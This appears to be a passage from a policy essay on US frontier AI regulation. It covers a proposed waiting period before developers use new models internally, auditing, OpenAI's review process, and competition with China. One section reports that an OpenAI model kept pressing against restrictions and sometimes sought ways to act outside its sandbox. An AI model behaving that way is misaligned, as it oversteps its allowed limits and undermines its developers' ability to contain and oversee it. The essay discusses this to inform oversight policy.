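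The FRONTIER Act requires less of developers. The version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July sets requirements that vary with the size of the developer, and was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. An independent auditor might find the early research in the 60-day case, but would have no breach to report unless a binding standard required the developer to wait.

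ARI's plan would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This duty would not forbid any use of a model, so a developer would break it by omitting or misdescribing a use. A dishonest company could omit the work on day 3, as it could from any report. But a regulator could prove a specific false answer more easily than a vague omission, and could check the answer against computing records and what employees said.

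Congress has been slow to act on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may be unreceptive. Bills that haven't passed before the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

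Anthropic's position has also been inconsistent. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for powers well beyond those in the bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Lawmakers could reasonably ask which version the company would support when a bill came to a vote.

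### OpenAI's own review

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it requires an internal review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review is well timed for the 60-day case, because someone has to approve the model before employees rely on it. But OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether the model has met it. If managers skipped the review, the evidence would be in the company's own records, which no regulator would automatically see.

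OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring.

Critics say outsiders can't judge such decisions. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that even if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee followed its process perfectly, the public would learn nothing, because the company has never published the standard it applies. The post asks companies to publish their criteria before they decide. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details of its security controls secret, but it could still publish what a model must achieve to pass.

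The review may also miss problems. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after finding failures that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was supposed to work.

### Whether testing can be kept apart from use

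One of these incidents happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model. The test was itself AI research, because staff have to give a model research to do to find out whether it is good at it. If it finds a faster way to train the small model, people who read the result may learn something useful for building the model's successor.

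Sceptics can therefore argue that no waiting period will keep the new model's ideas out of the next one. Under the test used earlier, reading the result counts as testing and adopting the method counts as real work, but researchers can't forget what they have read. A regulator could limit the problem by approving a list of tests in advance, restricting how much computing they use, and separating the staff who run them from those building the successor. Some ideas would probably still spread, but the developer would gain much less from them than from 57 days of coding and experiments by thousands of copies of the model. A rule that separates testing from real work imperfectly could therefore still prevent most of what it was meant to prevent.

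Testing also carries risks. OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. A waiting period that allows unlimited testing doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes during the wait.

A strict wait could also keep a developer from finding problems that appear only in ordinary work. OpenAI argues that a developer can use what it learns from deployment to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access. Amodei's rule allows this, because staff in sales or customer support could use the new model immediately. The hash rule does not, because it bars everything except safety testing, but it is easier to enforce. An auditor can treat any job outside the test environment as suspicious. If the model were already running all over the company, the auditor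 would have to work out which of thousands of legitimate jobs helped develop its successor.

The strict version seems better for a first rule, at least if the wait is short. Staff lose little by using the previous model for sales and support for another 10 or 14 days, and the auditor's job is far simpler. If the wait were several months, the lost experience would matter more, and allowing ordinary office work after the first few weeks might be sensible.

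### China and smaller developers

Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development. The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, it would have American companies develop AI as slowly as they could without losing to China.

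Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz summarises his answer to those who fear that any slowdown would give China the lead: the United States has other ways to restrain China, and it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills aimed at restraining China.

Both sides accept that America's lead limits how long a purely domestic slowdown can last. A four-month delay would be modest with a two-year lead, but it would use up most of a six-month lead. The case for a longer wait therefore depends heavily on either a larger lead or an agreement with China. A 14-day wait doesn't require either one, though critics such as Lifland would say this is because such a short wait achieves so little.

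Competition among American companies raises a similar problem. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model's training as "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made all of them wait would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, provided each could trust the regulator to catch any that didn't wait.

Smaller companies worry instead that rules written with the largest developers will suit those developers. A waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier would fall on the leaders and could help other companies catch up, but licences, audits and detailed computing logs cost money whatever a company's size. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are meant to address this. A waiting period could do the same by letting smaller developers file a hash and a short statement of use, with a full audit only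 if the regulator found a reason to doubt them.
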